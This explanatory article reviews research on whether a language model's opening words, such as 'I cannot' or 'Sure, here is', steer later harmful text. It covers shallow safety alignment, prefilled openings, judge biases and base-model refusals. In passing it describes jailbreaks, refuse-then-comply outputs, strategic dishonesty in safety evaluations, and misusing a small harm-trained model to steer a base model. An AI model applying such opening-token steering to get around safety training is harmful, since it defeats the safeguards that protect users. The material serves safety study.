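# Autoregressive steering: do a language model's opening words make later harmful text less likely?

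## How a model's first words bear on the rest of its answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People sometimes ask them for help with something dangerous or illegal, and developers train the models to decline. The refusals tend to begin with "I cannot", "I apologize" or something similar. Autoregressive steering is the influence of such first words on the rest of the answer. For safety, the question is whether an opening in a certain style makes later harmful text less likely, and by how much.

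### One token at a time

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Software splits text into tokens before the model receives it, and the split can vary. *Prefix Guidance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "studying", which can enter a model whole or as "study" plus "ing". At each step the model takes in the prompt and all the tokens written so far, and it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then either takes the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), with a temperature setting that flattens or sharpens them first. It adds the chosen token to the text and the next step starts from there, a process called autoregressive generation.

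Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of a whole answer. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) defines a language model as a product of this form. Zhao and colleagues write out this product for chat assistants, where x includes the user's words, the developer's standing instructions, and the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

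Every later factor is conditioned on the first token, so in an answer of 300 tokens, 299 factors depend on it. The formula doesn't determine how strong that dependence is, but in practice it can be strong. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, describe models' tendency to continue in the direction their text has already taken, which they call autoregressive consistency.

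Some tokens carry subject matter and others set only manner or structure. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, call the latter stylistic tokens and list "Thank", "However" and "sorry" among them. Three kinds of opening (the first few tokens of an answer, usually 1 to 20) consist largely of such tokens:

- A refusal opening declines the request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, quote "I cannot fulfill your request" from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an assistant model made by Meta.
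- A polite opening is courteous and leaves open whether help will follow. Lin and colleagues give "Thank you for reaching out!"
- An agreeable opening signals willingness to answer, as "Sure, here is" does.

Courteous openings and refusal openings overlap. Qi and colleagues count "I apologize" as a refusal opening, though it is also courteous. But the distinction matters, because an experiment with "I'm sorry, but I cannot" tests an apology and a refusal together, so researchers can't separate their effects.

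### The comparison, with invented numbers

For a harmful request x, an opening s makes harm less likely if P(harmful continuation | x, s) is lower than P(harmful continuation | x). The first is the probability of harm once the answer has begun with s, and the second is the probability of harm when no opening is specified.

The probability without a fixed opening is itself an average over all the openings the model might write, each weighted by how often it occurs:

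P(harm | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) × P(harm | x, s)

Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 96% of the time, and 1% of those answers turn harmful anyway. The other 4% of the time it opens some other way, and 60% of those answers are harmful. The overall probability of a harmful answer is then 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.0336, or about 3.4%. These numbers are invented, but 96% is close to the rate Qi and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests in a standard set.

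Now suppose that further training lowers the probability of a refusal opening to 0.5 but doesn't change how the model continues any opening. The total probability of harmful text becomes 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.305, or about 30%, which is nine times what it was before.

In this example, forcing the refusal opening every time would reduce harm from 3.4% to 1% in the original model and from 30% to 1% in the altered one. The opening is equally effective in both models, and the drops are different sizes only because the baselines differ. So a small drop in a model that already refuses nearly everything is weak evidence that opening words matter little. Models that seldom refuse on their own are a clearer test, and Qi and colleagues found that harm fell steeply when they supplied refusal openings to models without safety training.

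### Openings the model wrote and openings someone supplied

In most experiments of this kind, the experimenter writes the opening of the model's answer and lets the model continue from there. This supplied opening is also called a prefill. The method would be of limited interest if models treated supplied text differently from their own.

For one model with a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, the distribution of continuations is the same whether the model generated the opening s or someone supplied it. Each factor in the product depends on x and the earlier tokens, not on who wrote them. The model computes next-token probabilities from the token sequence, so identical sequences give identical probabilities, up to hardware rounding errors. Supplying s therefore sets P(s | x) to 1 in the sum above and leaves P(harm | x, s) unchanged.

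A language model generates each word by conditioning on the earlier ones, including its own, so a word it drew at random then counts as evidence about the intention behind the text. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) discusses this property as a defect, but it is convenient for studying openings.

Two papers seem at first to contradict the equality. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token distributions, or how widely probability is spread across tokens. In assistant models, entropy was three to four times lower when the preceding text was the model's own than when it came from elsewhere. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether someone had inserted part of their earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged inserted text that opposed its usual preferences in 9 to 35% of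 cases, depending on the insertion method, and never flagged text it had written itself.

Both results are consistent with the equality, because the cues are in the tokens. Wang and colleagues traced detection mainly to a mismatch of style. In some transcripts, the model picked up on hidden formatting tags that a testing tool had added and that a person reading the conversation would not have seen. If the model had sampled the same tokens itself, however unlikely that was, its next-token probabilities would have been the same. The two papers establish that "the same opening" must mean identical tokens, including invisible ones. They also point to a limit on what researchers can learn by supplying an opening. If the model would almost never begin that way on that prompt, the experiment measures P(harm | x, s) correctly, but for a situation that almost never arises in ordinary use.

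### Why the prompt has to stay fixed

Once the prompt varies, openings that a model wrote are no longer interchangeable with openings that someone supplied. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains the principle for models that generate sequences of actions. Observing an action and forcing it lead to different predictions about an outcome when a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome, but to the same prediction if that cause is observed. Here the common cause is the prompt. A harmful prompt makes a model more likely to open with a refusal and also more likely to produce harmful text, which rarely follows a harmless question.

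Comparing answers that begin with a refusal to the other answers in a large log of real conversations can mislead us about whether refusal openings reduce harm. Suppose the invented model described above answers 10,000 harmful requests and 90,000 harmless ones. On the harmless requests, it wrongly opens with a refusal 1% of the time and never produces anything harmful.

| Requests | Answers with a refusal opening | Harmful among them | Answers with another opening | Harmful among them |
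|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 harmful | 9,600 | 96 (1%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| 90,000 harmless | 900 | 0 | 89,100 | 0 |
| All 100,000 | 10,500 | 96 (0.9%) | 89,500 | 240 (0.3%) |

On harmful requests, answers that open with a refusal turn harmful 1% of the time, compared with 60% for other answers. Across all requests in the log, however, answers that open with a refusal are more than three times as likely to be harmful as other answers. This reversal comes entirely from the mix of requests, since most refusals are replies to harmful requests.

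Restricting the log to harmful requests helps, but probably not enough. A model may readily refuse blatant requests but comply with disguised ones, and then some of the apparent benefit of the opening would be due to the kind of request.

The same opening can also lead to different text on different prompts. Zhao and colleagues made Vicuna, an open chat model, begin its answers with "I'm sorry". It then called a harmful request unethical and illegal, but when asked to name three topics related to fitness from a list, a harmless request, it made up an excuse, claiming that the list was incomplete. Asvin G. and Lindsey placed the words "Haggis is" after a request to describe haggis and after a request to think of any food. They did the same for seven other subjects. In all eight pairs, the assistant model's continuation was more uncertain after the open-ended request, where the model had not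 been going to write about that subject.

A sound experiment generates answers to each harmful request with and without the opening, then averages over requests, so that both conditions contain the same requests in the same proportions.

### Deciding which answers are harmful

Studies usually measure the harmfulness rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer a judge rates as harmful. Qi and colleagues use 330 requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, covering 11 kinds of misuse, and have the language model GPT-4 judge each answer. Definitions of harm vary. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) requires content that is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for fulfilling it. It applies this test to passages rather than to the whole answer, so one passage that meets all three criteria makes an answer harmful, however many warnings surround it.

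An older method, which needs less computation, searches the answer for stock refusal phrases. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) gives a typical list of 14, including "I cannot", "I apologize, but" and "As an AI". An answer that contains any of them, anywhere, counts as a refusal. This makes the method nearly useless for studying openings. If an experimenter starts every answer with "I cannot fulfill", the method counts 100% of them as refusals, whatever the model writes next, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Yang and colleagues found answers that refuse first and then comply among those produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training.

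Their benchmark scores each method by how reliably it rates harmful answers above harmless ones to the same request. Three methods based on phrase matching scored between 0.000 and 0.005 out of 1, while four judges made by giving a language model grading instructions scored between 0.507 and 0.750. The gap is wide even allowing for the scoring, which is harsh on phrase matching because a method gets no credit for a request if it mistakes a single harmful answer for a safe one.

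Researchers have dealt with the errors of phrase matching in different ways. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) keeps phrase matching for a refusal score and adds a separate safety score from a classifier. The 2025 work on sparse autoencoders bases its main results on a judge alone. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge written rules for cases where phrases mislead. For example, an answer that stays on the harmful topic but omits the actionable details counts as a refusal. Refusal judges also make mistakes on mixed answers. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), a widely used refusal judge wrongly flagged partial refusals and refusals followed by general information on the harmful topic.

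An opening can sway even a judge that sees the whole answer, which is more awkward for the present question. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gave 11 language-model judges pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology at the start of one, so the correct verdict was a tie. Most judges called the apologetic copy safer, one of them almost every time, although one judge showed almost no preference and another tended to favor the copy without the apology. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models, with shifts of at most 15 percentage points. In *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), adding a refusal sentence before unchanged harmful text flipped 19.9% of one judge's correct verdicts, but only 1.7% when the same judge had a rubric that graded content only. Agreeable openings cause the opposite error.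 In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, one judge gave an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1 to answers that consisted of "Sure, here is" and an empty promise, against its explicit instructions.

Both errors exaggerate the effect of openings, because they make answers that open with a refusal look safer than they are and answers that open with agreement look more harmful. A difference of a few percentage points between two openings could therefore come from the judge alone. Large differences are harder to attribute to the judge. If it wrongly cleared a fifth of all harmful answers, a true rate of 60% would be measured as 48%, still far above 1%.

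### Base models, alignment tuning and KL divergence

Many of the experiments compare a model before and after it became an assistant. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, may answer a question, but Lin and colleagues note that it may also repeat the question or add new ones. Alignment tuning is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Lin and colleagues describe two stages of this training, one using example answers and the other using people's preferences between answers.

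Researchers can give both versions the same prompt and the same partial answer, and compare the probabilities that each assigns to the next token. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) condenses the comparison into one number. For distributions P and Q over the tokens v of the vocabulary it is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

The value is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts more probability on tokens that Q considers unlikely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of beginning an answer to a harmful request with "I" is 0.9 for the tuned model and 0.1 for the base model. If we treat all other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If both models have the same probabilities for the fiftieth token, the divergence there is zero.

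The average KL divergence at each token position, taken over many answers, shows where in an answer the tuning has changed the model. Qi and colleagues use the term shallow safety alignment for safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens. However, KL divergence measures only the size of a change. It rises whether the model has learned to say "Hello" or to refuse, so interpreting the values also requires looking at the tokens themselves.

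## What alignment tuning changes in a model's wording

In December 2023, Lin and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions one token at a time and found that alignment tuning had changed few tokens. The changed tokens were mostly stylistic and mostly near the start of an answer. The idea that a handful of opening words accounts for much of the effect of alignment tuning goes back to this comparison. Later experiments tested the idea more directly by putting such words into a base model's text and measuring what followed.

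### Ranking an assistant's words with its base model

Lin and colleagues had the assistant write a complete answer by greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the request and everything the assistant had written so far, and checked where the assistant's next token ranked among the base model's probabilities. They call a position unshifted if the token also ranks first for the base model, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

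Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbor's house while she is away, and the assistant answers, "I cannot help you enter a house without permission." If we count each word and the period as one token, the comparison might come out like this (the ranks are invented):

| Assistant's token | Base model's first choice | Rank of the assistant's token | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | First | 5 | shifted |
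| cannot | would | 12 | shifted |
| help | help | 1 | unshifted |
| you | you | 1 | unshifted |
| enter | with | 3 | marginal |
| a, house, without, permission, period | the same | 1 each | unshifted |

Seven of the ten tokens are unshifted, and eight are in the base model's top three.

The comparison covered 1,000 requests. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, slightly above the 5 to 7% that Lin and colleagues give for three pairs of models. Those pairs were Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat, Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Only Llama-2-Chat was trained on people's preferences, while the other two assistants learned from example answers alone. Even so, much the same words shifted often in all three pairs, including "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To".

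Some of the shifted tokens, such as "Hello" and "Great", set a friendly tone. Others begin a list or a closing reminder. Still others relate to safety, including "Instead" and the first part of "apologize". Most of the words that carried the facts were in unshifted positions. In one answer, the base model also ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first, as it did most of the details about the breed's weight and length.

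The two models' predictions become more similar as the answer goes on. KL divergence falls with position, and the probability the base model gives the assistant's token rises, approaching 1 toward the end. Soon after the fifth token, the average rank of the assistant's token is better than five. These averages mostly reflect ordinary conversation, since 800 of the 1,000 requests tested helpfulness and 200 were harmful or adversarial.

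### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their counts as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from its original training on text, and that alignment tuning mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to people. The LIMA paper (2023) proposed the hypothesis after a model with 65 billion parameters became a capable assistant through fine-tuning on only 1,000 example answers.

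The counts fit the hypothesis but don't establish it, partly because they weight every token equally. In the invented answer above, the two shifted tokens make it a refusal. If the base model gave "I" a probability of 5% and then "cannot" 2%, it would open this way about once in 1,000 attempts, even though 80% of the answer's tokens are in its top three.

A single shifted token can also change an answer's content rather than its style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. The assistant correctly gave the total as $694. Given the same working, the base model's first choice for the digit 6 was 8, which would have made the total wrong.

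The other problem is that the base model ranked each later token with the assistant's opening already in place. Its top choice differed from the assistant's token at 22.3% of positions. If those positions were spread evenly, the base model writing greedily by itself would diverge from the assistant's text between the fourth and fifth token on average. Because they cluster near the start, it would probably diverge sooner. The counts don't measure what it would have written after that.

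Once a base model is given an assistant's opening words, we would expect it to agree with the assistant's later tokens whether or not the opening steers them, because the middle of almost any coherent text is easier to predict than its beginning. Lin and colleagues mention that a base model can fluently complete an answer from the words "Thank you for asking! The", but to find out whether the opening steers the rest, researchers have to change the opening words and compare the results.

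### Supplying words where the base model is uncertain

In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a large base model writes the answer, and a much smaller assistant model supplies a word whenever the base model is uncertain, meaning that its most probable next token has a probability below a fixed threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The base model then continues from the new text until it is uncertain again. Neither model gets any further training.

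They chose this rule after repeating the ranking comparison on larger models. On grade-school math problems, when the top token of Llama-2-70B had a probability below 0.1, the model disagreed with its chat version more than 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the shifted positions while flagging 11% of all positions. A small assistant can often replace a large one at these points. For Llama-2 on open-ended requests, the large assistant's top token at shifted positions was among the small assistant's top three 69.7% of the time. For OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the figure was 46.9%.

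In one of their examples, Llama-2-70B by itself gave a wrong answer to a math problem immediately, with no working. After a small assistant supplied "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the same base model went through the steps and reached the correct answer. Averages over 11 benchmarks of math, reasoning and general knowledge show a similar benefit (scores in percent):

| Model family | Large base model | Small assistant | Large base model with words from the small assistant | Large assistant |
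|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The small assistant typically supplied about 10% of the tokens, most of them formatting or transition words.

The first column makes the gain look bigger than it is. Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of the grade-school problems alone and 74.6% with help from the 2B assistant, but it probably failed many of them alone because it didn't give a usable answer, since the assistant solved 63.8% by itself. It is more informative to compare the combination with the small assistant. The combination scored about 15 points higher for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 and 9.5 higher for OLMo, and the base model must have contributed that difference. So these base models had abilities that a few well-placed words could bring out.

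Small differences in the inserted text affected the quality of answers. When the Llama-2 assistant supplied only the token "Sure", the base model would add "ly", and answers that began with "Surely" were usually worse, so Fei and colleagues insert whole words. An unsuitable word can also spoil an answer. When asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, Gemma-2-27B alone gave a repetitive answer that used many such words, but with the small assistant's help it wrote "You are a helpful assistant."

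Fei and colleagues also tested safety, using the harmful requests from Lin and colleagues' set. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the base models much safer with the inserted words than without them. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about openings in particular, because the small assistant can insert words anywhere in the answer. Each time, it first drafts up to 16 tokens. If its answer ends within that draft, the whole draft goes into the text and generation stops. A refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request" is well under 16 tokens long, so the small assistant may have written some of the refusals in full, with no continuation from the base model.

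Fei and colleagues warn that someone could also use the method to generate harmful text by pairing a large base model with a small model trained to produce it.

### Whether a few words narrow what follows

If stylistic words steer a base model, its range of continuations should shrink once they are in place. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this range with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. For a request x and answers of N tokens, it is

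B(x) = exp(H(answer | x) / N)

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers. A model that chose evenly among four tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4. A model that always wrote the same answer would have a branching factor of 1. There are far too many possible answers to compute H exactly, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled answers per request.

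In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, alignment tuning cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, but the drop could be much larger at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2. With a branching factor of 1.2, a model begins nearly every answer to a given request in the same way.

But the branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in base models too, and it fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. A drop after an inserted opening could therefore come from simply having more text to continue from. Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's answer with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both base models and assistants, so the decline doesn't depend on alignment tuning. The jump after the random tokens also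 shows that adding text doesn't always lower the branching factor.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of stylistic words with a procedure from Fei and colleagues. Llama-3-70B, a base model, wrote most of each answer, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word wherever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these insertions came early. The branching factor fell quickly on open-ended requests, and more slowly but still considerably on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Yang and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't give a single number for the size of the drop. They conclude that the base model could already produce the low-branching answers typical of assistants, and that a few stylistic tokens are enough to elicit them.

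That conclusion is plausible, but the procedure inserts words where the base model is most uncertain, and it can keep doing so throughout the answer. Part of the drop may therefore come from removing uncertain positions one at a time, rather than from the influence of early words on later ones. A cleaner test would insert only the opening and let the base model write the rest without further insertions. It would also include a control opening of the same length that is coherent but doesn't sound like an assistant.

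A more basic limit for safety is that the branching factor doesn't distinguish a firm refusal from firm compliance. Yang and colleagues give "Sure" as their example of a stylistic token. In response to a harmful request, an opening like that could narrow the continuations to harmful ones.

### How much of alignment is restyling

Chen and colleagues tried to measure what share of alignment consists of changes in wording. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and a final matrix W, the output layer, turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers left the base model's layers unchanged and trained only a correction to the output layer, ΔW, so the scores changed from Wh to (W + ΔW)h. They trained ΔW to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the assistant's, as measured by KL divergence.

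They call whatever this correction can capture superficial knowledge. It can change which token comes out, but it leaves the way the model processes the text untouched. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows:

| Test | Base model | Base model with corrected output layer | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math, correct answers (higher is better) | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative answers (higher is better) | 34% | 66% | 68% |
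| ToxiGen, toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AdvBench, harm score on harmful requests (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The corrected 13B model also matched the assistant on toxicity and harm. Across both sizes, the correction recovered 58% of the improvement in math and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that restyling accounts for a large part of alignment, especially in safety, but not all of it. In the pastry problem, for example, the corrected model laid out orderly steps as an assistant would, but added the three amounts incorrectly and got $894.

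Across 100 test answers, the base model and the assistant differed most in about the first 10 tokens. The correction brought the KL divergence close to zero there, but was less successful with later differences.

The correction takes h as its input, and h already depends on the whole request. To refuse harmful requests and still answer math problems, the correction must use some difference between them that the base model's layers compute without any alignment tuning. The likely explanation is that base Llama-2 already represents something like the harmfulness of a request, and that alignment tuning connects this to words of refusal. If so, the change in wording is "superficial", but it depends on fairly sophisticated processing of the prompt.

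The safety test was also easy. AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests, and both the assistant and the corrected model scored at the bottom of the harm scale. The test did not measure how they respond to disguised requests, where they might differ.

A base model can learn an assistant's style and become more harmful. In the same study, when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B base model on LIMA's examples, its harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63. The 13B model's score rose from 4.34 to 4.61. Presumably the examples trained the models to answer requests fully and included few refusals. The effect on safety therefore depends on which stylistic tokens the training makes more likely.

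Chen and colleagues also transferred the correction to a model that had lost its safety training through further fine-tuning. It restored 88% of the alignment effects without lowering the model's MMLU accuracy.

### What newer models show

Lin and colleagues' percentages describe 7B models from 2023, and Chen and colleagues' main results also come from Llama-2. Repeating such comparisons requires the base model's probabilities, which companies generally don't release for their leading commercial assistants, so the evidence on newer models comes from open ones.

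The narrowing that Yang and colleagues measured also appears in more recent model families. Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a branching factor of only about 1.1 to 1.4. Alignment tuning had a milder effect in OLMo-2. Its developers released intermediate versions, so Yang and colleagues could compare the training stages on a story-writing task. In the 7B model, training on example answers lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and training on preferences lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, preference training had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for example answers.

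Yang and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out reasoning before they answer. These were Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. On MMLU, they had a lower branching factor than ordinary Llama-3 assistants of the same sizes at every length compared, including the earliest positions.

Text that such a model has already written also limits what it can still do. Yang and colleagues kept the first 25 or 200 tokens of the 8B reasoning model's answers and sampled new continuations. Performance on MMLU dropped substantially in both cases. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes the branching factor work, describes a similar test in which the answer was chosen by a vote among several continuations. Votes were more accurate when the continuations branched early than when they branched late. Voting helps only if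 the continuations make different mistakes, and those that share a long beginning probably share many of their mistakes.

Results from Llama-3 weaken the claim that alignment tuning adds little besides style. When Fei and colleagues applied their method to the large base model, it improved on most benchmarks but often did worse than the small assistant that was helping it. On grade-school math, Llama-3-70B scored 39.7% alone and 68.5% with words from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.3% alone. The 70B assistant scored 82.8%. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Meta's later training of Llama-3, which aimed to strengthen math, coding and reasoning as well as conversational style. On a harder math benchmark, the 8B assistant scored 51.9% without worked examples in its prompt, while the 70B base model scored 41.4% with them.

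Yang and colleagues used the same two models and found that the small assistant's words lowered the base model's branching factor on MMLU. In Fei and colleagues' test, those words raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy on MMLU from 57.9% to 66.2%, still 12 points below the 70B assistant's 78.4%. The inserted words narrowed the range of the base model's writing, making it more like an assistant's, but did not provide the rest of what alignment tuning would have taught it.

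## Refusal openings supplied to models without safety training

In the nudging experiments, the small assistant could insert words anywhere in an answer. Qi and colleagues tested the opening alone by supplying the first two to five words of a refusal and having a base model write the rest.

The models were the base versions of Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, and Gemma-7B, which Google released in 2024. Each received the 330 harmful requests of HEx-PHI with no opening, and again with each of five refusal openings. Qi and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.9, drawing only from the most probable tokens that together held 60% of the probability, and GPT-4 judged them. They did the same with the assistant versions of both models. The harmfulness rates, in percent, are identical in the first version of the paper (June 2024) and in the version from the ICLR conference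 (2025):

| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B, base | Llama-2-7B, assistant | Gemma-7B, base | Gemma-7B, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 0 | 85.4 | 2.1 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 0 | 8.7 | 0 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Without an opening, base Llama-2 gave harmful answers to about 226 of the 330 requests. The number fell to about 54 after "I cannot" and to about 7 after "I apologize, but I cannot". Across both base models, the openings reduced the number of harmful answers by between 76% and 99%. The assistants refused nearly every request even without an opening, so we can learn little from their results.

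In the introduction to the June 2024 version, Qi and colleagues claim that "I cannot fulfill" is enough to make a base model as safe as an aligned one. This is nearly true of Gemma, where the base model with that opening scored 2.7% and the assistant without an opening scored 2.1%. It is less true of Llama-2, where the figures were 5.4% and 0%. They left the sentence out of the introduction to the conference version.

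### An apology with and without a refusal

When the supplied opening was only an apology, about 14% of answers were harmful in both base models. Adding "but I cannot" cut the rate to about 2% in Llama-2 and 1% in Gemma. Stating the refusal therefore seems to reduce harmful answers much more than an apology alone.

But the apology alone removed 79% of the harmful answers in Llama-2 and 83% in Gemma. In Llama-2, it worked about as well as "I cannot".

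The apology may have worked mainly by leading to a refusal. Suppose that after "I apologize", the base model goes on to refuse in a share q of its answers. Suppose also that those answers turn harmful as often as answers that begin "I apologize, but I cannot", and that the rest turn harmful as often as answers with no opening. For Llama-2 this gives

14.4 = 2.1 × q + 68.6 × (1 − q)

so q is about 0.82. The same calculation for Gemma gives 0.84. If the base models followed roughly five apologies in six with a refusal, the tone of the apology need not have had any effect of its own. Qi and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is possible.

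The openings differ in length, which complicates the comparison. The most effective of the five, "I apologize, but I cannot", is also the longest, and "I cannot fulfill" did better than "I cannot" in both models. Longer openings leave less room for the text to change direction. "I cannot" might continue as "I cannot recommend this method highly enough", whereas "I cannot fulfill" almost has to continue with something like "your request". Neither two-word opening was consistently better, since "I apologize" resulted in slightly less harm in Llama-2 and "I cannot" resulted in clearly less in Gemma.

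Qi and colleagues did not test a five-word apology that announces no decision, such as "I apologize for the delay", or a courteous opening that is neither an apology nor a refusal. Researchers would need both to separate the effect of announcing a decision from the effect of the opening's length.

### Why a base model would continue a refusal

Qi and colleagues attribute the result to what base models learn from ordinary text. They write that following the start of a refusal with "an absence of fulfillment" is a natural pattern in language. For example, a company that begins a letter with "We are unable to offer you a refund" rarely goes on to offer one. A model that learns to predict such text will also learn, without any safety training, that help seldom follows a refusal. If so, safety training can take a shortcut by making refusal openings more likely without changing how the model continues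 from them. Qi and colleagues' KL measurements, which compare base models with assistants, suggest that current training does this.

Lyu and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They gave base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability the models assigned to each token of both responses. In the refusals, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then leveled off. They consider values around 0.5 high for open-ended text, since many wordings can express the same thing. The probability also rose in the harmful answers, so the base models tended to continue whichever kind of response had begun.

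These measurements support the explanation only modestly, because almost any text becomes easier to predict as it goes on. These refusals were also probably easier to predict than most text, since Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote them in its formulaic style.

An experiment on mathematical reasoning gives stronger evidence that openings get their effect from training text. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, a base model whose developers publish its training data. In the later part of that data, 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning begin with "Okay". When the researchers started the model's answers with a period, a paragraph break and "Okay", its accuracy on a math benchmark rose from 42% to 78%.

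The researchers then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of 10 billion tokens from those data and repeated that stage of training, keeping the starting model, data order and random seed the same. With "Chicken" in the opening, the model trained on the unedited sample solved 2.4% of the problems, while the model trained on the edited sample solved 37.2%, about the same as it did with "Okay". An arbitrary word acquired the effect because of the text that followed it in training.

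None of these studies has tested the role of refusals in the training text experimentally, for example by removing them all and then supplying "I cannot". The existing evidence is correlational. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from Olmo-3's training sources, each with a paragraph beginning "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". They compared the model's internal states while it wrote answers with its states while it processed training documents. When the researchers supplied "I'm sorry" as the opening, more of the closest matches came from the refusal documents than when they supplied no opening.

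### Base models that refuse on their own

The phrase "As an AI" suggests another explanation. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted a great deal of chatbot output online, including refusals. A base model trained on such text could have learned to refuse by imitating safety-trained assistants. Its response to "I cannot" would then indirectly reflect their safety training, and calling it a model without safety training would be misleading.

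Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that base models refuse some harmful requests even without a supplied opening. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to a chat version of each. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Each group refused 3% of harmless requests.

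Kissane and colleagues generated one answer per request by greedy decoding and counted it as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". They also read answers as a check. Phrase matching is less of a problem here than when the experimenter writes the opening, because these models generated their own first words. But it measures only how often a base model opens with a refusal, P(s | x) in the earlier notation, and not how often harm follows such an opening, which Qi and colleagues tested.

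LLaMA 1 is an important test of the rival explanation because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT existed. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues pushed LLaMA 1's internal states toward refusal, it often responded that it didn't understand the request or wasn't able to do it. They call these "incompetent refusals".

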